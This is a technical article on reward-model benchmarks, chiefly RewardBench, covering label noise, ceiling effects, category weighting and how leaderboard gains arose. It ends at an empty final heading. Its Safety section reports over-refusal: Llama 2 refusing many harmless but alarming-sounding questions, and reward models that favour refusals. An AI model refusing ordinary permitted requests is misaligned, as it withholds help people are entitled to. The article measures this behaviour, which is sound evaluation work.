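# Ceiling effects and category difficulty in reward-model benchmarks

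## What a reward-model benchmark measures

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a score for that answer. Developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement because nobody can write down a rule that recognises a helpful reply, and people cannot read every answer that a language model generates in training. A developer pays people to compare a limited number of answers, trains the reward model to predict their choices, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

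Errors in a reward model can carry over into models trained with it, and a benchmark can check for them beforehand with little compute. The benchmark consists of prompts with answers of known quality, and the result is the share of cases in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Most benchmarks group their items into categories such as chat, safety, mathematics and code, which differ greatly in difficulty. In some categories, the leading models have been close to 100% since 2024, while in others they still fail often. The meaning of a two-point gain therefore depends on the category.

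### From two scores to a probability

The unit of data is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better (the chosen answer) and the other worse (the rejected answer). In one pair from Anthropic's public data, the prompt asks for a singer's home address. The chosen answer refuses, and the rejected answer gives an address.

Training needs a bridge from scores to choices. The usual one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it as the basis of the most common training objective. If two answers have the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person picks answer 1 is

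$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The predicted probability that the chosen answer is better than the rejected one depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 differ by 1.5, so the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same 82%, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0.20 if the chosen answer leads by 1.5 and 1.70 if it trails by 1.5.

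The 82% is a prediction that can be checked. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) plotted how often their reward model agreed with the human label against the difference between the two scores. A model trained only on helpfulness judgements followed the formula closely, while one also trained on harmlessness judgements was slightly underconfident.

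### Classifiers, implied scores and judges

Benchmarks compare reward models that are built in quite different ways. The simplest kind is a trained classifier. To make one, a developer replaces a language model's output layer with one that returns a single number, then trains the model on preference pairs with the penalty above.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips this step and trains the language model itself on the pairs. A score is still implicit in the result, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, explain. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ it is

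$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the reference model from which training started, and $\beta$ a constant. The term with $Z$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. What counts is how much training raised or lowered each answer's probability. Suppose answer A went from one in a million to two in a million, and answer B from eight in a million to four. B is still the more probable answer, but A has the higher implied score. The reference model matters a good deal here: when Lambert and colleagues left it out and compared the bare probabilities, all fourteen DPO models in their table lost ground, by between 4.5 and 18 points on average.

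A generative judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess answers in words. It may rate each answer separately or name the better of two, which the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) calls pointwise and pairwise scoring. The prompt can change the result. Malik and colleagues try two prompts and report whichever works better for each model. Because all these systems rank one answer above another, a benchmark can place them in one ranked list.

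### Accuracy, headroom and the ceiling effect

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Some newer tests put one correct answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing baseline to 25%. Both formats consider only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 9. Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of what a developer ultimately wants, a better language model. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's course calls it "a proxy for a proxy".

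A category is a group of items that a benchmark reports as one score, such as Safety or Math. It often contains several subsets, each drawn from one source. A Safety category might combine a subset of dangerous requests, where the better answer is a refusal, with a subset of harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the better answer is to help. Because the category score averages over both, a reward model that always prefers refusals can get a middling score even though it fails on the harmless requests.

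How much a score reveals depends on the test items. Suppose a hypothetical test has ten pairs, each containing a correct answer to a simple question and a piece of gibberish. Models A and B both score 10 out of 10, although only model A can spot a wrong sign in a page of algebra. If four of the pairs are replaced with pairs of algebra solutions, where the rejected solution contains a single wrong sign, model A might get three of the four right, for a total of 9. Model B would have to guess on those four, for a total of about 8. The original test could not detect this difference in ability, and the new totals still understate it because both models get the six easy pairs right. On the algebra pairs alone, model A scores 75% and model B about 50%.

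A ceiling effect is the loss of visible differences between models when their scores crowd near the highest attainable score. Headroom is the distance between a model's score and that maximum. Neither model had any headroom on the first version of the test. A benchmark in this state is often called saturated, a term that *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) links to a statistical test.

"Easy" here always means easy for a particular model. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) defines a data set's difficulty relative to a family of models and measures it by how much information those models can extract from the input. The same ten pairs could leave a small model from 2022 plenty of room to improve and a recent one none.

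### The tests before 2024

Until 2024, reward models had no benchmark of their own. Developers usually tested them on held-out parts of data sets from earlier projects, and three of those data sets were used repeatedly.

For Anthropic's Helpful data, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a language model and pick the more helpful of two replies at each turn. They allowed no ties and dropped the comparisons with the weakest stated preference, but they did not screen workers for agreement. Their own judgements later matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. They had not expected workers to do much fact-checking, and found that workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

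The Stanford Human Preferences data set takes 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 question-and-answer forums on Reddit and infers the better comment in each pair from votes and timing, without hired annotators. A comment counts as better if it was posted later than the other and still has the higher vote score, since it had less time to collect votes. According to Stanford's description of the data (2023), the preferred comment need not be the more factual one, and a visible high score attracts further votes. After training on this data, a model with three billion parameters reached 72 to 73% accuracy overall and 65 to 80% on individual forums.

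OpenAI's summarization data is the oldest of the three. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, written by various models or by the original posters. They trained their labelers closely, with instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, but two labelers still agreed on only 72% of pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI's later project on following instructions, reports a similar 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data.

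### Disagreement as a ceiling

According to Lambert and colleagues, disagreement of this kind held accuracy on the Anthropic and OpenAI data to between 60 and 70%. They take the range from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which examined problems with the labels. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different random orders and averaged the score difference for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

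Some of these labels look like mistakes. In one pair, the user asks how to study efficiently. The chosen answer remarks that this is a tough question, while the rejected answer gives advice. The average difference is −5.86, which gives the official label a probability of 0.3% under the Bradley-Terry formula. In other pairs, neither answer is better. When a user asks for help with a running routine, both replies ask what kind the user has in mind, and the difference is 0.0027, which gives a probability of about 50%. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. It matched the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive difference, 54.4% of those with a difference near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest difference. GPT-4 can also be wrong, and it may share some biases with the ten models, but such a steep drop in agreement is hard to explain if the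 labels are mostly sound.

Near-ties probably account for more of the disagreement than outright conflict does. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a small check in which two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs and could call a pair equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other did not. When annotators have to choose a winner, their labels for many such pairs are noise.

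Wrong or disputed labels limit the score a model can reach, regardless of how easy the items are. If three labels in the ten-pair test are wrong, a perfect judge scores 7 out of 10. The highest score a perfect judge could reach, given such labels, is called the noise ceiling. A model that scores 70% on this test has no headroom left, even though its score is well below 100%.

The 60 to 70% is a rough estimate of that ceiling, because it measures how often people agree with each other, and a good judge can match the labels more often than another annotator would. Suppose that a share $q$ of all annotators, at least half, favours one answer in a pair. A judge who always sides with the majority matches a randomly drawn label with probability $q$. Two random annotators agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is never more than $q$ and equals it only when the annotators are unanimous or evenly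 split. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes one pair of summaries that split its annotators 11 to 11 and another on which all agreed. If every pair were either unanimous or evenly split, 72% agreement would mean a noise ceiling of 72%. If $q$ were the same for every pair, the ceiling would be about 83%. The ceiling for OpenAI's summarization data should lie somewhere in between.

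The scores that Lambert and colleagues publish fit this account better than they fit a hard stop at 70%. One model reached 76.7% on the summarization data and another 75.7% on Anthropic Helpful. Some models in their comparison had also trained on other parts of these data sets, which can teach a model the annotators' habits along with their judgement. The best result on the Stanford data was 80.9%, but the researchers had kept only pairs with a wider margin in votes, to make them easier to tell apart. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which concerns the labelling of emotions, another task on which annotators disagree, treats a score above the estimated ceiling as a sign of a ceiling set too low, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, and never as evidence of superhuman performance.

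The clearest example of the two ceilings comes from Stiennon and colleagues, where a single reward model met both. On summaries of news articles, the model agreed with the labelers 66.5% of the time, and the labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. The researchers also altered human-written summaries by swapping the roles of the people in them, which made the summaries false, and the model picked the original 97.2% of the time. It had little room to improve on either test. The labels were the obstacle on the news summaries, so better labels might have made more room there, but only harder items could have done so on the role-swap test.

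Annotators can produce better labels with more effort. The OpenAI researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing the pairs. The noise ceiling also varies by category. For the benchmark *RMB* (2024), annotators agreed on 70% of the pairs about helpfulness and 86% of those about harmlessness, so a reward model with equal scores in the two categories would have less room to improve on helpfulness.

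For RewardBench (2024), Lambert and colleagues instead looked for pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that a person can verify, such as a bug or a factual error in the other answer. They argue that a good reward model should get 100% of such pairs right. Choosing pairs this way removes much of the noise, so how soon scores reach the ceiling depends on how difficult the pairs are.

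## RewardBench in 2024 and the unequal difficulty of its categories

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released RewardBench on 20 March 2024. The launch post, Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), covers just over 30 reward models, and Lambert and colleagues had tested 75 by June. The core of the benchmark is 2,985 preference pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning.

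The researchers took most of the prompts from existing tests of language models and selected or made two answers for each. They wanted the subsets to differ in difficulty, with some that many reward models could solve almost completely. Several people checked the pairs by hand and had to drop contradictory ones, but they could not skip a pair for being hard, since that would have made the test artificially easy.

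| Category | Subset | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (358) | AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| | AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B, similar average length |
| | AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tulu 2 DPO 70B | text-davinci-003 |
| | MT Bench Easy | 28 | rated 10 | rated 1 |
| | MT Bench Medium | 40 | rated 9 | rated 2 to 5 |
| Chat Hard (456) | MT Bench Hard | 37 | rated 7 or 8 | rated 5 or 6 |
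| | LLMBar Natural | 100 | follows the instruction | departs from it |
| | LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | follows the instruction | answers a similar one from the same data |
| | LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | follows the instruction | answers a similar one by GPT-4 |
| | LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | follows the instruction | unhelpful on purpose, by GPT-4 |
| | LLMBar Manual | 46 | follows the instruction | misleading, made by hand |
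| Safety (740) | Refusals Dangerous | 100 | refusal | dangerous text |
| | Refusals Offensive | 100 | refusal | offensive text |
| | XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | refusal | compliance |
| | XSTest Should Respond | 250 | compliance | refusal |
| | Do Not Answer | 136 | harmless answer | harmful answer |
| Reasoning (1,431) | HumanEvalPack, six languages | 984 | working code | code with a bug |
| | PRM Math | 447 | reference solution | wrong solution by a model |

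A fifth group, Prior Sets, adds about 17,000 pairs for continuity with earlier work. It combines parts of the Anthropic, Stanford and OpenAI data described above with 221 pairs from another Anthropic set. Scores on Prior Sets depended heavily on the kind of reward model. Starling-RM-34B, a classifier that had not been trained on these sources, scored 71.4, while Tulu 2 DPO 70B scored 52.8, little better than guessing. Both models scored around 97 on Chat.

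### Why Chat was easy

Three of the five Chat subsets come from AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a language model's answers to those of a fixed reference model. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the chosen answers in the Easy subset, won 97.7% of these comparisons, while Alpaca 7B, which wrote the rejected ones, won 26.5%. Even the Hard subset has a 45-point gap between Tulu 2 DPO 70B (95.0%) and the older text-davinci-003 (50.0%). The other two subsets use answers that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 10 for the benchmark MT Bench. The MT Bench Easy subset pairs answers rated 10 with answers rated 1, and the answers with very low ratings were often gibberish or repetitive text.

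With gaps this wide, a reward model needs little skill to score well on Chat. StableLM 2 Zephyr, which has 1.6 billion parameters, scored 96.6 there, the same as GPT-4o. On Chat Hard, it scored 46.7 and GPT-4o scored 70.4.

Some doubtful pairs remained after the hand-checking. The researchers print one of them as an example of an accepted item. Its prompt asks how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a paragraph. "Amazon" appears seven times, but the chosen answer gives 2 and the rejected answer gives 1. The label is defensible because the chosen answer is closer on this word, even though both counts are wrong.

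### Why Chat Hard was not

Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built it to test whether language models used as judges notice when an answer departs from its instruction. For the largest subset, Neighbor, they matched each instruction with the most similar one in the same data set, subject to an upper limit on similarity. The chosen answer was usually a weak model's reply to the original instruction. A stronger model or a person wrote the rejected answer in reply to the neighbouring instruction. If the prompt asked for a list of French rivers, the rejected answer might be a polished account of German ones.

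The other adversarial subsets vary this idea. For GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For GPTOut, the researchers asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were unhelpful or incorrect. Most of its attempts failed because they were either correct or obviously wrong. The researchers made the Manual pairs themselves.

To remove the easier candidates, they then had four judges based on ChatGPT compare each pair in both orders, and they dropped any pair for which most of the eight verdicts were right. The 319 adversarial pairs make up 70% of Chat Hard, so "hard" in this category largely meant hard for ChatGPT in 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of the same family, still got only 14.9% of the Neighbor pairs right, which is far below chance and means that it regularly chose the fluent response that answered the wrong question.

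Disputed labels explain little of this. Experts agreed with one another on 94% of LLMBar pairs, which puts the noise ceiling between 94% and about 97% by the calculation used above for summaries. GPT-4 with a simple prompt got 93.5% of the Natural pairs right but only 64.2% of the Neighbor pairs. Its accuracy on Neighbor rose to 85.4% when Zeng and colleagues added rules for judging to the prompt and had GPT-4 first write its own criteria and sample answer. Much of the difficulty for GPT-4 therefore came from the way they asked it to judge.

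*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) describes Chat as comparing bad answers with good ones, and Chat Hard as comparing good answers with great ones. The description of Chat Hard fits its 37 MT Bench pairs, where the ratings are close and the answers differ mostly in style. In the adversarial LLMBar pairs, however, the rejected answer may well be better written, and is wrong because it does not follow the prompt.

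### The first scores

At launch, the five leading models scored between 91.6 and 98.0 on Chat and between 43.5 and 65.2 on Chat Hard. Thirteen of the top twenty scored above 90 on Chat. Three months later, in June 2024, all of the top twenty scored above 92 on Chat, and the best, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, scored 99.4 (two errors in 358 pairs), so the category had almost no headroom left. On Chat Hard, nineteen of these models scored between 47.1 and 76.8, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a generative judge, scored 80.6.

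The score of 76.8 belongs to ArmoRM, an eight-billion-parameter reward model that had the highest overall score in June. It got 93.0% of the LLMBar Natural pairs and 86.5% of the MT Bench pairs right, but 67.9% on Neighbor and 66.0% on GPTOut. Lambert and colleagues describe the Natural pairs as similar to those in Chat. The Natural and MT Bench pairs together make up 30% of Chat Hard. A model that got 90% of those pairs right and guessed on all the adversarial pairs would score about 62, higher than twelve of the top twenty models did in June.

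The relative difficulty of the adversarial subsets also varied between models. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, scored 87.2 on GPTOut and 56.7 on Neighbor, whereas ArmoRM did about equally well on both. Zeng and colleagues had warned that GPT-4 might have an unfair advantage on GPTOut because it wrote the rejected answers. The scores are consistent with that, but GPTOut has only 47 pairs, and Claude 3 Opus, from another company, had an even wider gap between the two subsets.

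### Safety

RewardBench uses prompts from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) to catch reward models that always prefer refusals. *XSTest* contains 250 harmless questions of ten types that are worded like dangerous ones. Some use a word with a second meaning, such as killing a Python process. Others place violence in a harmless context, such as building a weapon in the video game Minecraft. *XSTest* also contains 200 unsafe questions as contrasts, mostly made by changing a few words in the harmless ones, so that "process" might become "person".

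Language models of the time made this mistake. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to certain words.

Lambert and colleagues paired a helpful answer with a refusal for each of the 250 harmless questions and marked the helpful answer as chosen. For the unsafe questions they marked the refusal as chosen, but they kept only 154 of the 200 because no model they tried had complied with the other 46. The dangerous and offensive requests in the two Refusals subsets also needed harmful answers. They first tried Zephyr, but it produced these answers inconsistently, so they switched to Dolphin, a version of Mistral 7B without the usual restrictions.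 They used GPT-3.5 for the refusals, which were more varied and detailed than GPT-4's.

The average over these subsets can be misleading. UltraRM-13b, which Lambert and colleagues describe as focused on helpfulness, scored 54.3, close to chance. Yet it was right on 94.8% of the harmless questions with alarming words and only 18.0% of the dangerous requests. (The full results in the same paper show the same pattern with different figures: 56.0 overall, 94.4 on the harmless questions and 30.0 on the dangerous requests.) Two models with nearly equal averages can also have opposite faults. Eurus-RM-7b scored 81.2 overall, with 94.8 on the harmless questions and 70.0 on the dangerous requests. PKU-Alignment's Beaver cost model scored 81.8 overall, with 35.2 and 99.0 respectively.

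The published averages also appear to contain a weighting error. They match the subset scores only if the counts of the two XSTest subsets are swapped, so that the 154 unsafe questions are weighted as 250 and the 250 harmless ones as 154. This favours models that prefer refusals too often. With the right counts, UltraRM's score rises from 54.3 to 58.0, while the score of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which did badly on the harmless questions, falls from 74.8 to 69.2. A model that preferred a refusal in every pair would score about 79 with the published weights and about 66 with the right counts, if the harmless answers in Do Not Answer count as refusals.

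Subset scores are more informative than category averages about a change in training. According to Lambert and colleagues, the alpha and beta versions of Zephyr-7B differ only in how the developers filtered the preference data, with refusals removed for beta. Beta scored 3.7 points higher than alpha on Chat and 13.3 points lower on Safety. Within Safety, the score fell from 48 to 30 on dangerous requests and from 58 to 32 on offensive ones, but rose from 96.8 to 97.6 on harmless questions with alarming words. Beta had mainly lost the preference for refusals where they were appropriate, but the Safety average alone would suggest a general decline in judgement about safety.

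### Reasoning

The code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 problems in each of six programming languages. Each faulty program still runs but produces a wrong result and fails at least one test (*OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023). In one example, the only fault is a missing call to `abs`, which returns a number without its sign. According to Lambert and colleagues, many chosen and rejected programs differ by just one or two tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

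The two programs in such a pair have the same layout, the same comments and almost all of the same code, so a reward model has to recognize what the missing token does to reliably choose the correct one. Some of the weakest models got about half of the code pairs right, the rate expected from guessing, and many in the middle of the ranking got 75 to 90%. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 96.0% and 99.4% in each of the six languages. Scores on the whole Reasoning category ranged from about 33 to 97, with models at many levels in between, so it separated models of different ability better than Chat did.

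Mathematics contributes to this spread differently. Lambert and colleagues paired reference solutions to competition problems with incorrect solutions from a specially trained version of GPT-4, and the two solutions in a pair usually differ throughout. Mathematics and code each count for half of the category score, although there are 447 mathematics pairs and more than twice as many code pairs.

GPT-4 Turbo got 67.3% of the mathematics pairs right, which brought its Reasoning score down to 82.7. An OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters had the opposite profile. It scored 77.5 on the category, with 95.1% in mathematics and between 48.8% and 68.3% in the six programming languages. The small model probably recognized the correct mathematics solutions by their format, a risk that Lambert and colleagues acknowledge for this category, rather than being much better than GPT-4 Turbo at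 finding mathematical errors. Another OpenAssistant model was right on every Python pair but only 0.6% of the C++ pairs, a gap that cannot reflect how well it understood the two languages.

### Qwen, Tulu and a reversed order of difficulty

For most models in 2024, Chat was much easier than Chat Hard. Chat Hard scores also depended on a model's training data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that versions of Llama 3 70B trained on three older preference data sets scored no higher than 60 on Chat Hard, while one trained on the newer HelpSteer2 data scored above 80.

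Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B-Chat even scored higher on Chat Hard (69.1) than on Chat (53.6). Ai2's Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which is about the same size, scored 56.1 on Chat Hard and 97.5 on Chat.

| Subset | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | **53.6** | **97.5** |
| AlpacaEval Easy | 50.0 | 99.0 |
| AlpacaEval Length | 73.7 | 96.8 |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 32.6 | 98.9 |
| MT Bench Easy | 57.1 | 92.9 |
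| MT Bench Medium | 62.5 | 95.0 |
| **Chat Hard** | **69.1** | **56.1** |
| MT Bench Hard | 64.9 | 67.6 |
| LLMBar Natural | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 59.8 | 25.0 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 53.2 | 40.4 |
| LLMBar Manual | 80.4 | 52.2 |

Tulu scores higher than Qwen on every subset of ordinary pairs, including the two in Chat Hard, but lower on all four adversarial subsets, where the rejected answer tends to look better than it is. This rules out the simple explanation that Qwen is the stronger judge but failed at easy questions.

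Lambert and colleagues do not directly explain the reversal. They remark that the Qwen models improved less steadily with size than the Tulu models, and think this is probably because the test material was unlike Qwen's training data. That could explain Qwen's poor results on Chat, but not why Qwen did so well on pairs that most other models got wrong.

A small part of the Chat gap may come from which model wrote the chosen answers. In AlpacaEval Hard, Tulu 2 DPO 70B wrote all of them, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a smaller model trained on the same data, very likely favours them. Without this subset, Tulu would still score about 97 on Chat and Qwen about 61, so most of the gap would remain.

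Differences in how the models respond to polished writing would explain more. A preference for polish raises scores on Chat, where the stronger language model usually wrote the chosen answer, and lowers them on the adversarial pairs. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, preferred Alpaca 7B to GPT-4 Turbo in 91 of the 100 AlpacaEval Easy pairs. It scored 62.9 on Chat Hard, above Claude 3 Opus at 60.3, but is unlikely to be the better judge of instructions. The evidence is weaker for the 7B model, whose 50.0 on AlpacaEval Easy suggests no preference about polish more than a preference against it.

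Qwen and Tulu are both DPO models, so their implied scores depend on a reference model. When Lambert and colleagues left the reference model out, Qwen gained 35.8 points on Chat and lost 29.9 on Chat Hard, which put it at about 89 and 40. Tulu scored about 86 and 34 under the same change. Using only their own probabilities, then, both models score far higher on Chat than on Chat Hard. The reversal must come from the reference model or from what training changed relative to it.

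The comparison may not have used the right reference model for Qwen. Qwen's developers had said only that they trained the chat models with DPO, without naming the starting point. Lambert and colleagues tried a similar but wrong reference model with other DPO models and got results close to guessing. Qwen's reference cannot have been as bad as that, because including it raised the model's Safety score by 28 points. But it could still have been an earlier or later version than the one from which DPO training started, and the implied scores would then mix the effects of DPO with those of other training. Repeating the test with the correct reference model would show whether the reversal came from Qwen's training or from how the researchers scored it.

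## How the leading models reached the ceiling, and where their last gains came from

ArmoRM led the open models on RewardBench in June 2024 with an overall score of 89.0. Six months later, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a classifier from the company INF, led with 95.1. By May 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) described the benchmark as "no longer relevant" for comparing the best reward models.

The two scores are not quite comparable because only the earlier one includes Prior Sets, the noisy older data, which Lambert and colleagues had counted at half the weight of a main category. Most models did worse on Prior Sets than elsewhere, so models without a Prior Sets score had an advantage. In *Separate Scores*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, Haoxiang-Wang complained that ArmoRM ranked below a weaker model for this reason. The maintainers then left Prior Sets out of the ranking by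 default. ArmoRM scored 90.8 without it, so the rise to December was 4.3 points.

### What one pair is worth

The overall score is now the plain mean of the four main categories, with mathematics and code weighted equally within Reasoning:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \frac{\text{Math} + \text{Code}}{2}\right)$$

Each category can therefore contribute up to 25 of the 100 points, with up to 12.5 each for mathematics and code. Dividing these points by the number of pairs gives how many points each pair is worth.

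| Part of the benchmark | Pairs | Points available | Points per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 25 | 0.070 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 25 | 0.055 |
| Safety | 740 | 25 | 0.034 |
| Mathematics | 447 | 12.5 | 0.028 |
| Code | 984 | 12.5 | 0.013 |

One Chat pair counts as much as five or six code pairs. The Safety figure is an average. ArmoRM's published Safety score of 92.2 fits the swapped XSTest counts described above. Under those counts, an unsafe XSTest question is worth 0.055 points and a harmless one is worth 0.021. With the correct counts, the score would be about 90.5.

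Each Chat pair counts more toward the overall score than a pair in any other category, but a strong model gets few of them wrong. ArmoRM scored 96.9 on Chat, 3.1 points short of a perfect score. Chat makes up a quarter of the overall score, so closing that gap would add only 0.8 points. A perfect score in Reasoning would add 0.7 points, in Safety about 2, and in Chat Hard 5.8, more than the other three together. ArmoRM got about 11 pairs wrong in Chat and 106 in Chat Hard, and correcting 14 of the Chat Hard errors would have raised its overall score as much as correcting all 11 Chat errors.

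### A gain taken apart

The same arithmetic shows where one improvement came from. *REVISEVAL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changed how a generative judge works without training it further. The judge first rewrites one of the two answers, chosen at random, using the other as guidance. It then compares the two original answers, using the rewritten one as a reference. With GPT-4o as the judge, the RewardBench results were:

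| Category | GPT-4o alone | With RevisEval | Change in correct pairs | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 98.60 | 97.76 | −3 | −0.21 |
| Chat Hard | 79.17 | 83.55 | +20 | +1.10 |
| Safety | 92.03 | 93.51 | +11 | +0.37 |
| Reasoning | 94.47 | 95.53 | +15 | +0.26 |
| Mean of the four | 91.07 | 92.59 | | +1.52 |

Chat Hard accounts for 1.1 of the 1.5 points. The method removed about a fifth of GPT-4o's errors in each of Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning, but Chat Hard had the most errors relative to its weight in the overall score.

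Zhang and colleagues give overall figures of 91.96 and 93.47, which also differ by 1.5 points, but the agreement is a coincidence. Their figures fit the share of all 2,985 pairs judged correctly, an average in which Reasoning has nearly half the weight and Chat Hard 15%. On that basis, the 20 pairs gained in Chat Hard are worth 0.7 points, less than half of the improvement. (Their Reasoning scores also seem to count every pair equally, so the official weighting could shift the last category slightly.)

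The loss of three pairs in Chat might be due to chance. But the same thing happened on a larger scale with GPT-4o mini, assuming that the last row of the results, labelled GPT-4o, is meant to be the mini model. Chat fell by 3.1 points, or 11 pairs, while Chat Hard rose by 5.0. Here Reasoning contributed as much to the mean as Chat Hard did, rising by 5.1 points, because the smaller model started at 81.2 and had far more to gain. Zhang and colleagues write that their method consistently improves the judge on RewardBench, which is true of every category except Chat.

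### From 90.8 to 95.1

The leading reward models of 2024 show the same pattern. The table lists the scores that developers or the leaderboard published for ArmoRM and five strong successors.

| Model | Chat Hard | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.8 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 92.2 | 90.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 87.1 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.4 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
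| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 85.7 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 95.1 | 94.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 89.9 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 91.0 | 96.6 | 99.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |

Chat Hard accounts for about 3.6 of the 4.3 points by which INF-ORM leads ArmoRM. Reasoning adds 0.5 and Safety 0.4, while Chat reduces the lead by 0.1. None of the ten leading models in December 2024 matched the 99.4 on Chat that FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM had reached by June, before most of the competition took place.

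Models with nearly equal mean scores could have quite different strengths. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward took first place on 1 October 2024, 0.3 points ahead of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. It led in Chat, Safety and Reasoning but trailed by 5.7 points, or 26 pairs, on Chat Hard. Its developers, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, broke that gap down by subset. The Skywork model led by one pair on each of LLMBar Natural, Neighbor and Manual, and the other 23 pairs came from GPTInst, GPTOut and MT Bench Hard.

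Wang, Bukharin and colleagues argue that GPT-4 supplied the labels for these three subsets, and that the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences from training data that GPT-4 had also labelled. GPT-4's ratings do decide which answer counts as better in MT Bench, but in the two LLMBar subsets GPT-4 mainly wrote the misleading instructions or answers. Skywork's training data included 8,504 pairs from a set called OffsetBias, in which strong models wrote rejected answers that look well-formed but contain specific errors. The Skywork model may have done well on the LLMBar subsets because it had been trained on similar misleading answers. Under either explanation, its lead on Chat Hard came partly from training data that resembled the test.

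Later general-purpose models make this more plausible. *R3* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, used as a judge, scored 98.4 on Reasoning but only 81.6 on Chat Hard. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives a newer judge, DS-V4-Flash, 80.1 on Chat Hard. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork classifier of 2024 is still about ten points ahead of both, although it is not a more capable model overall. A better prompt might close some of the gap, as it did for GPT-4 on LLMBar, but the last points on Chat Hard seem to depend more on specialised training than on general ability.

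### How Skywork chose its training data

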